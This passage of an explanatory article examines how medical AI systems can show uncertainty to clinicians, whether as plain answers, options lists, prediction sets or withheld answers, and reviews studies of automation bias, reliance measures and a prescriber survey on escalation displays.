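# How AI systems show uncertainty to clinicians: listing options, declining to answer, and the effect on decisions

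## What can an AI system show a clinician when it is unsure?

Medical AI systems take in a patient's record, images or test results and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a proposed treatment. Most advise a clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse practitioner or other professional who diagnoses or treats patients, but a few now act without one. All of them make mistakes, and most can produce a number that helps flag them, such as a probability or how often repeated runs give the same answer. Designers have to decide what the system should show on screen when that number suggests a mistake.

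A hypothetical 68-year-old man who smoked for decades arrives at the emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. He has a mild fever, a wheeze and swollen ankles, and his chest X-ray is hazy at the base of both lungs. He could have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that smoking usually causes. Doctors call this list of possible explanations the differential diagnosis. Finding the right one matters because the standard treatments differ: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD.

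Suppose an AI system estimates the probabilities for the main cause of a patient's symptoms as 45% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure, 15% for COPD and 5% for anything else. It can present this result to the doctor in at least five ways.

| Display | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "Pneumonia" |
| Answer marked low confidence | "Pneumonia (low confidence, 45%)" |
| Competing-options summary | "Pneumonia 45%, heart failure 35%, COPD 15%", with no recommendation |
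| Prediction set | "Pneumonia, heart failure or COPD", with a note that such lists contain the true cause in 90% of cases |
| Clinical data only | The history, examination, blood results and X-ray, with no AI answer |

The first two displays name only pneumonia. The second also shows that pneumonia is less likely than not, at 45%, but it leaves out the main alternative, which the doctor needs to know to choose the next test. If heart failure is almost as likely as pneumonia, the patient needs a different work-up than if the remaining probability is spread across ten unlikely diagnoses.

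The competing-options summary and the prediction set are easy to confuse because both list diagnoses. The summary gives each option a weight for this patient. The prediction set comes with a 90% guarantee that applies to the method over many patients, so it does not mean that this man's list has a 90% chance of being right. The set is longer when the system is less certain, so an easy case might yield one diagnosis and a hard case four. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that medical language models were less accurate where their sets were larger.

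A patient can have pneumonia and heart failure at the same time. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians such cases, with a model that scored pneumonia, heart failure and COPD separately from 0 to 100. These scores need not add up to 100, and a high score for pneumonia does nothing to rule out heart failure. The screen can also show two of the scores and replace the third with the message "the model defers to you".

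### Two things that go by the name of abstention

Papers on medical AI use "abstain" to mean two different things. An autonomous system may stop before it acts and send the case to a clinician, which is more clearly called "escalation". Or a system may withhold its answer on all or part of a case and leave the judgement to the clinician, which is better called "abstention".

Doctronic, an AI service that has let Utah residents renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines since January 2026, is a working example of escalation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, it is designed to send uncertain cases to physicians. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the chatbot transferring patients to a doctor at the company's own telehealth service when a request needs more attention. Neither article makes clear what that doctor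 then sees. It is also unclear how often uncertainty is the reason for a transfer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports company data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. But the pilot also requires physicians to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, so the number of requests the AI did not complete is not a count of uncertain cases.

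An AI system that only gives advice can still withhold an answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes an advisory tool that makes no suggestion when its confidence is below a threshold, such as 6 on a scale of 1 to 10, so that the doctor has fewer and better suggestions to check. Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar design, called selective prediction, which shows only the predictions that a rule classifies as reliable.

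A system can escalate a case and still list options. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses "abstain" both for halting an autonomous prescription and for showing a screen with no recommendation. Yet its survey of prescribers starts with a case the AI has already escalated and then offers four of the five displays above, all but the prediction set. Decision2Care, an emergency-medicine agent tested on 546 past admissions in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), could also support both. It kept the 269 diagnoses in which it had high confidence and flagged the other 277 for review, including 67 of its 71 errors. It also logs a probability for every option at every step, so a reviewer could open a flagged case and see the full list. The test used stored records, and no clinician had to act on the flags. For the breathless man,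 such a system would hold back the antibiotic order, page the doctor on call and show the probabilities of 45, 35 and 15 percent.

### What a figure of 45% can mean

The reliability of a stated probability depends on its calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a system is calibrated, about 45 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 45% probability of pneumonia have the disease. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* points out that calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients. A model can rank nearly every patient with pneumonia above every patient without it and still report 90% where the true rate is 60%. A model that gave every breathless patient the average risk for that group would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a clinician tell which of them were more likely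 to have pneumonia. Calibration is also measured across groups of patients, so it does not explain why the system is unsure about a particular patient.

An AI system can be unsure for two broad reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the case itself, so more training data would not remove it. In the breathless man, fever suggests one disease and swollen ankles another, and patients like him turn out to have different diseases. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, for example, gives a 0.443 probability of allergic sensitisation for people with a middling level of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), because some people with those results are sensitised and some are not.

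Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. It would arise if the breathless man had had a lung transplant and the training data contained almost nobody like him. In the allergy model, it arises for people with low IgE and a high eosinophil count, because the estimate for them is based on 36 people.

An interval around the estimate is one way to show this second kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical patient with a head injury. An existing calculator puts the patient's risk of death or severe disability at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range means high risk. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, the calculator would have been of little use to the doctor. Intervals widen for patients whose characteristics were rare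 in the development data, and Riley and colleagues accept that doctor and patient may then reasonably set the model aside. A bare "45%" doesn't show whether the case is a close call or the model had too little data on similar patients, although the sensible response differs.

### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. A doctor who tells a colleague that the pneumonia tool is dependable is expressing trust, and if she then changes her diagnosis from heart failure to pneumonia because of the tool's output, she is relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that either can occur without the other, since people sometimes follow an adviser they distrust because they have nothing better, and sometimes overrule one they generally trust.

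Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, as when the man has heart failure but the doctor treats him for pneumonia because the tool suggested it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A doctor with this bias might notice the man's swollen ankles, think of heart failure, and still write "pneumonia". Showing a confidence figure does not reliably prevent overreliance. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with uncertainty scores in view and agreed with incorrect predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the rate doesn't show how many of those 12 responses would have been wrong without the AI.

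Errors can also be false positives or false negatives. In diagnosis, a false positive is diagnosing pneumonia in a patient who does not have it, and a false negative is missing pneumonia in a patient who does. In treatment, a false positive is giving antibiotics to a patient without pneumonia, and a false negative is not giving them to a patient with it. Jabbour and colleagues scored diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD in the same way. They scored each condition separately, so a single patient can yield a false positive for pneumonia and a false negative for heart failure. The treatment can also be right when the diagnosis is wrong, as when a doctor thinks pneumonia is unlikely but gives antibiotics to be safe, and the patient does have pneumonia.

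### Measuring whether reliance was appropriate

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate good reliance from bad. The clinician answers alone, sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Each of the three answers is right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The measures drop the four in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's already match, since agreement from the start gives no sign of who was leaning on whom. From the rest come two ratios:

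- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the clinician switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the clinician held firm.

Both should be as near 100% as possible. Here are ten invented patients, with one yes-or-no question for each: does this patient have pneumonia?

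| Number of cases | First answer | AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

In four cases, the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The clinician switched to the AI's answer in three of them, so relative AI reliance is 75%. In two other cases, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The clinician kept the correct answer in one of them, so relative self-reliance is 50%. Overall, the clinician's accuracy rose from five out of ten cases to seven.

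A second clinician who gave the same first answers and then copied the AI every time would also finish with seven out of ten. Relative AI reliance would be 100% and relative self-reliance zero. The two clinicians would have the same accuracy, although the second would go along with any error the AI made. Neither would meet the stricter standard that Schemmer and colleagues set for "appropriate reliance", which requires the clinician and AI together to score higher than either alone, because the AI alone also scored seven.

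Published overreliance rates also need careful interpretation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found competing definitions of overreliance. The older definition counts a clinician as over-relying even if they were wrong from the start and stayed wrong when the AI was also wrong. Under that definition, the first clinician over-relied in two of three chances. Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes the case where the clinician was already wrong, so the rate becomes one of two.

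Both ratios require participants to answer once before they see the AI's advice. Jabbour and colleagues showed the AI's scores before participants decided, which is closer to how many tools work, so they had to compare accuracy on those cases with accuracy on cases seen without AI. Committing to an answer first may also change how a person weighs the advice.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

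Studies of these displays report preference, trust ratings, agreement with the AI, or accuracy, and a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another. LaRocco and colleagues measured preference, which is what clinicians say they want on the screen. A stated preference for a list of options does not show that the list improves diagnosis.

People's use of AI advice can change while their trust ratings stay about the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 lay participants to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice, and gave half of them highlighted words as an explanation. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the explanation and 4.40 with it. Relative AI reliance was higher with the explanation, at 39% compared with about 30%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

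*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines agreement as the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The first invented clinician scores 80%, and the one who copies the AI scores 100%. The copying clinician would still score 100% if the AI were usually wrong.

Accuracy is the measure closest to what matters for patients, but it can hide how physicians reached their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer exam-style questions alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171 decisions) and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48). So in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer. This happened in 15 of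 the 23 decisions where the physician thought a citation backed the AI, and in 2 of the 25 where no citation seemed to. The counts are small, and the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, so the link may not be causal. Figures of this kind are scarce for clinicians. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

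## What happens when a doubtful answer is shown as a plain answer?

If a system is unsure but shows only "Pneumonia", the doctor can't see the doubt and may treat a breathless patient for the wrong disease. Researchers have tested how wrong advice affects professional judgement, first in airline pilots and more recently in doctors. Most of these experiments gave wrong advice regardless of whether a system would have had reason to doubt it. They therefore measure the harm wrong advice does, but not how much of that harm a system could prevent by listing options or declining to answer.

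### Pilots with a bad route on the screen

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to steer around storms on four simulated flights. Ten pilots, chosen at random, sketched their own routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also have the computer find the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer showed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. All 30 had the same weather maps and could sketch alternatives.

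The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer would suggest a risky route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch their own routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and chance could easily produce a gap of three pilots between groups of ten.

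Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out at least two quite different routes in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so blind acceptance does not explain why those four pilots chose the bad route. Several of the four plotted a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third. They then accepted the computer's suggestion and showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the forecast for the eastern storms was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

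The first flight may explain why. The computer's route was reasonable there, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion took it, mostly after looking at the national map. The ten pilots who had to sketch chose their route one leg at a time, which made them zoom in where it passed close to the storm, and six of them chose to fly farther from it. Both groups had the same data, but sketching made pilots look at the doubtful part of the forecast while they were deciding.

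Some pilots who were given no suggestion also chose worse routes. On the second flight, the northern route had tailwinds and the southern one headwinds. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, but four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three sketchers never opened the wind map. On the third flight, one sketcher went all the way around the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

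Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. This is effectively a competing-options display. They did not test the design, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the listed routes and miss a better one.

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two ways of giving pilots advice about ice on an aircraft. Twenty-seven pilots, nine to a group, each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time.

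Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. In one comparison, the rate of stalls (in which a wing or tail surface loses lift) was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate commands worsened performance more than inaccurate status reports did, and the effect of inaccurate information was also greater when the type of icing was unfamiliar to the pilot.

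Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better than commands in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Emergencies are an exception. A pilot whose aircraft is about to stall may do better with a command, because the pilot then doesn't have to work out how to respond to the problem.

A diagnosis such as "pneumonia" is closer to the status display's "ice on the tail" than to a command such as "start antibiotics." This suggests that a plain diagnosis would be safer than a plain treatment order, because the doctor still has to decide what to do, though pilots also performed worse when the status display, which was a plain answer too, was wrong.

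### Doctors given wrong answers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an early clinical version of this experiment, in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a purported AI system. Sánchez's (2026) review of how AI affects diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the readers' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as evidence that still needs confirmation, because readers in a study may behave differently from those responsible for a patient.

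Older software has caused similar problems. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

Language models increase the risk because they give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using such models and checking their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. Half the physicians received recommendations without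 errors. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points.

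Participants did not have to use ChatGPT's advice, but about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. So the freedom to ignore the model and a course on the weaknesses of language models did not protect these physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether warning cues would help, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

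The first trial had no group without ChatGPT, though, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with advice that was wrong in three of the six cases than they would have done with no advice. The benefit from sound advice in the other three cases may have offset the harm.

### Sixty patients who contradicted the label

A clinician who follows a wrong answer may later see how the patient fares, and might learn to distrust the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A label attributed to an AI marked 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

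In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

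In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave the drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians did not learn from the outcomes that the label was wrong, partly because their own treatment choices shaped those outcomes. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The gap comes entirely from who received the drug, but it looks like proof that the label was right. To discover the error, a physician would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups. A doctor who acts on plain answers in a clinic faces the same difficulty, with fewer similar patients and slower feedback.

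The AI label explains only part of the error. Physicians rated a useless drug at 47 even for patients the label marked as poor candidates, and people generally overrate treatments for conditions that mostly clear up anyway. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients can be attributed to the label. The study had no unlabelled group, so it is hard to separate the causes of the remaining error.

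Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. The disease was new to everyone, nobody had told the physicians whether the system was validated or experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the early prescriptions, but a weaker one of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

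The physicians in the first experiment also reported how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust in a tool could therefore learn little about how closely they follow it.

### What correct answers are worth

Plain answers also do a lot of good, and the best evidence of benefit comes from larger and better trials than the evidence of harm. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms did not rise. Cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds were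 no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

Colonoscopy software that flags suspected growths during the procedure gives doctors something much like a plain answer. In a trial of 685 patients, it raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer. One before-and-after study also suggests that routine use of such software makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Their detection rate without the software was 28.4% before routine use and 22.4% after.

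In these tasks the AI marks something the doctor can then look at. Diagnosis from a written history is harder to check at a glance, and the gains there have been smaller. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly helped physicians with patient-care tasks.

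A correct answer on the screen helps only if the doctor uses it. According to an essay covered by the trade magazine Medical Economics in August 2026, doctors reject correct answers partly because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate than one's own judgement. This tendency appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

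Chanda and colleagues' study of 46 physicians allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of mistake. Their assistant, CORA, gave one answer per question and no confidence figure. Accuracy rose for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. The published counts also show how accurate each physician would have been by copying CORA every time.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Right if copied from CORA |
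|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 473 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 171 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **736** | **608 (82.6%)** | **644 (87.5%)** |

Physicians followed CORA to a wrong answer 17 times, but kept their own wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one. On these questions, relying on CORA too little led to more than three times as many wrong answers as relying on it too much, and physicians would have got more right by always copying its answer. The first row also includes six decisions in which the physician dropped a correct answer that CORA shared, so reconsidering an answer can introduce errors even when the advice is correct.

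These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the plain answer. The researchers used only exam questions for which CORA had rated its sources as sufficient. With a less accurate system, the number of decisions in the second row would rise above 48, and copying the answer would soon be the worse policy. The table also counts all mistakes equally, so a missed melanoma counts the same as an unnecessary cream. A clinic would want to know which kind of mistake the wrong advice produced.

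### When a citation seems to back the answer

CORA's citations were supposed to let physicians check its answers. Before making a final choice, physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. They were instructed to judge this separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched to the correct answer in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) where at least one passage seemed supportive, and in 17 of 50 (34%) where none did. Apparent support also accompanied switches from correct answers to wrong advice, in the 15 of 23 decisions already described.

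Physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supportive passage, and on 65.8% of the rest. The danger is that a passage can seem to support a wrong answer. It may cover the right disease and drug but lack the fact that would settle the question.

The prestige of the source doesn't explain the effect, since the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. Poor layout doesn't explain it either, since the passages came with the relevant sentences highlighted. But the study had no version of CORA without citations, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passage more generously, so their rating could be a result of being persuaded rather than the cause.

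For a designer, this means that a citation under a plain answer can itself signal confidence. Physicians treated a passage that seemed to support the answer much as they might treat a high confidence score, although nobody had calibrated that signal. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such systems could flag a weak search, or show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, but they have not tested either idea.

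### Is this automation bias?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores in their trial to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information ordinarily impairs reasoning, and that the trial shows this familiar effect, not a special deference to machines. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a physician, and nobody would call that automation bias.

Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, and the only difference was whether some of it was wrong, so the trial could not isolate a bias towards machines. That would have required a third group who received the same wrong suggestions under the name of a colleague or a textbook. None of the clinical experiments described above had such a group.

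Some other evidence tends to support the objection. Before testing physicians, Vinas and colleagues ran their experiments on anonymous internet users. They did not explicitly tell these lay participants that an AI had produced the labels, but the participants still followed the false ones. The two groups differed in more than how the labels were described, so this is suggestive at most. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians rarely gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one when its citations did not seem to support it, whereas general deference to a machine would have led them to switch in those cases too.

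Still, the objection is only about what caused the errors, not whether they happened. In 1994, Layton and colleagues had already called labels such as "overreliance" too shallow to guide a designer, and asked instead what each version of the screen led pilots to look at. Rodman and Zwaan have a similar complaint about how researchers evaluate language models. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, they want studies to test whether a clinician reasons better with the model than without it, because removing bias from the model's output may not be enough to improve care.

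A designer's first step should depend on which of the two explanations is right. If doctors trust machines more than they should, the remedy is to weaken the machine's authority. The screen could show a warning, prompt the doctor for her own diagnosis before revealing the system's, or present the findings and leave the conclusion to her. Training would also be worth trying again, despite the result in Pakistan.

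If the problem is wrong information, whatever its source, those measures don't address it, and a warning might also discourage doctors from accepting correct answers. The designer should then improve the content by making the answers more accurate, hiding those most likely to be wrong, or supplying facts that would expose an error. For the breathless man, the most useful of these facts is that heart failure has a 35% probability. A list that left out heart failure would mislead the doctor just as the plain answer does.

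On present evidence, the best explanation is probably a mixture of the two causes, since neither fully accounts for the pilots' experience. The pilots who accepted the bad route had considered other routes and could see the weather, but nothing prompted them to doubt the forecast near the storms. Showing heart failure next to pneumonia could prompt that kind of doubt, and it makes sense under either explanation.

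Showing uncertainty can only work when the system's own probabilities reflect the doubt. The planted errors in the Pakistani trial carried no sign of doubt, and the flight planner could not represent an uncertain forecast. If the system had put the probability of pneumonia at 95% in a man with heart failure, a list of options would have given the doctor almost the same information as the plain answer.

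## Which display do clinicians say they want, and what do regulators ask for?

In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues published a survey that asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing rights what an AI system should show them when it is uncertain. Most wanted a list of options when several drugs were reasonable. When the system was uncertain because it had data on few similar patients, the largest group wanted no AI answer. Since 2022, US regulators have also treated lists more leniently than single recommendations, partly because they thought people accept a single answer too readily. They relaxed their position in January 2026.

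### Two reasons for doubt

The respondents were 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants, and 86% of them already used AI at work. Few wanted AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was about 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest, at 23.5%, for low-risk refills in patients without complex conditions.

The survey asked respondents to imagine an AI agent that prescribes new drugs and has just escalated a case because its confidence is low. In scenario A, several drugs are clinically defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour one. In scenario B, the patient's profile is rare in the agent's training data. Scenario A describes aleatoric uncertainty and scenario B epistemic uncertainty, though the survey used neither term.

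For each scenario, the clinicians chose among a plain answer, an answer marked as low confidence, a summary of competing options, and the patient's clinical data alone, which LaRocco and colleagues counted as abstention. They could also answer "unsure" or write in something else.

| Preferred display | A: several drugs defensible | B: patient type rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-options summary | 71.0% | 36.9% |
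| Patient clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Any other answer | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The comparison between scenarios includes 130 clinicians, and both shifts are much larger than chance would explain (p < 0.001). Hardly anyone wanted the screen to show a single decision. The last row stays below one in five, even though it also includes the "unsure" and write-in answers.

Clinicians showed no clear preference in Scenario B, though. About 61 chose abstention, short of a majority, and about 48 chose the list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some respondents wrote that they wanted both, which was not one of the choices.

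The wording may also explain part of the shift. A clinician who reads that several drugs are defensible will naturally want to know which ones, so scenario A comes close to describing an options list, while scenario B mentions no drugs. A fairer test would have kept the agent undecided between the same three drugs in both scenarios, changing only the reason. Just before the display questions, the survey also asked whether the two scenarios should change how the clinician approached the review, and 59.8% answered that they required a fundamentally different approach. Those clinicians may then have felt they ought to pick different screens.

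Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and only three worked in emergency medicine. LaRocco and colleagues found no meaningful differences by specialty, experience or familiarity with AI, but the subgroups were too small to rule out differences. The researchers also suspect that the topic attracted people with negative views.

### Should the display depend on the kind of uncertainty?

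LaRocco and colleagues wrote the two scenarios to test a rule that the model should list the options when the case is ambiguous and withhold any recommendation when it has too little relevant data.

1. Software can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.
2. The right response from the clinician depends on which kind it is.
3. In an ambiguous case, the options and their weights come from real data, so a list is informative and still leaves the decision to the clinician.
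4. For a patient unlike those in the training data, any output falls outside the range in which anyone has validated the model, so it has no sound basis for a recommendation.
5. Clinicians are prone to automation bias, which does most damage when the recommendation has no sound basis.

They conclude that the screen should show a summary of the competing options in the first situation and no recommendation in the second. They describe withholding the recommendation as a structural guard, which makes it more than a design preference.

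The premise about automation bias is the weakest. The experiments with wrong advice mostly gave people one wrong answer, so they are good evidence against showing a preferred option but much weaker evidence against a list that names three possibilities and recommends none. To rule out the list as well, LaRocco and colleagues would need evidence that it misleads clinicians in much the same way, which the survey could not provide.

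The claim that the model has no sound basis is also too strong for the case in the survey, because "rarely represented" does not mean "absent". If the breathless man had once had a lung transplant, the model's 45% for pneumonia might be worthless, but heart failure would still be worth considering, and seeing it listed would help a doctor who had overlooked it. The numbers deserve the most suspicion. A display could drop them and keep the names of the diagnoses, or keep both and warn that the system was trained on few transplant patients. The survey offered neither option, so some of the 46.9% who chose clinical data only might have preferred one of them.

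Real patients can also present both problems at once. The transplant patient has conflicting signs and is rare in the training data, so the rule gives two incompatible instructions. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that clinical cases often mix sources of uncertainty, and that methods for separating them may be unstable in practice. They reply that the separation need not be perfect, as long as each decision carries some uncertainty signal that others can audit. This is a good defence of showing uncertainty, but a designer can't use it to decide which screen the transplant patient's doctor should get.

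The rule is plausible, but the evidence shows only that many clinicians like it. LaRocco and colleagues write that the survey validates their requirements, but respondents treated no patients, real or simulated. A clinician who asks for only the clinical data may also miss something the AI would have caught.

### Escalation that clinicians would trust

The display matters only if the case reaches a clinician, and an overconfident agent will prescribe without review in cases that needed it. LaRocco and colleagues therefore also asked about calibration.

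In a survey, 133 clinicians rated the patient safety of two agents against an agent that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much better). The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06 (p < 0.001), so respondents on average thought uncalibrated escalation was worse than none. They may have reasoned that doctors who expect doubtful cases to arrive for review could stop looking for them. Some may instead have reacted only to the labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated", because the survey defined a "calibrated confidence-based escalation mechanism" only as one that halts and sends a case to a clinician when confidence is low, with no explanation of what calibration adds.

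In a separate question, 67.4% said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without such a mechanism. Clinicians who oppose all AI prescribing could also have chosen this answer, and the low support for prescribing without sign-off suggests that many did. The figure therefore does not show how many would permit AI prescribing with one in place.

Respondents did not agree on who should set the confidence threshold for escalation. A combined 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or other oversight bodies, and 5.3% chose AI companies.

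### Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

The survey then described a patient who had a serious adverse reaction after an AI agent issued a new prescription. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5. The story had four versions.

| AI confidence | What happened before the reaction | Organisations rated above individuals? |
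|---|---|---|
| Low | No confidence shown, no escalation | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| High | No confidence shown, no escalation | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Low | Confidence shown, case escalated, clinician agreed | Yes (p = 0.017) |
| High | Confidence shown, case escalated, clinician agreed | Yes (p < 0.001) |

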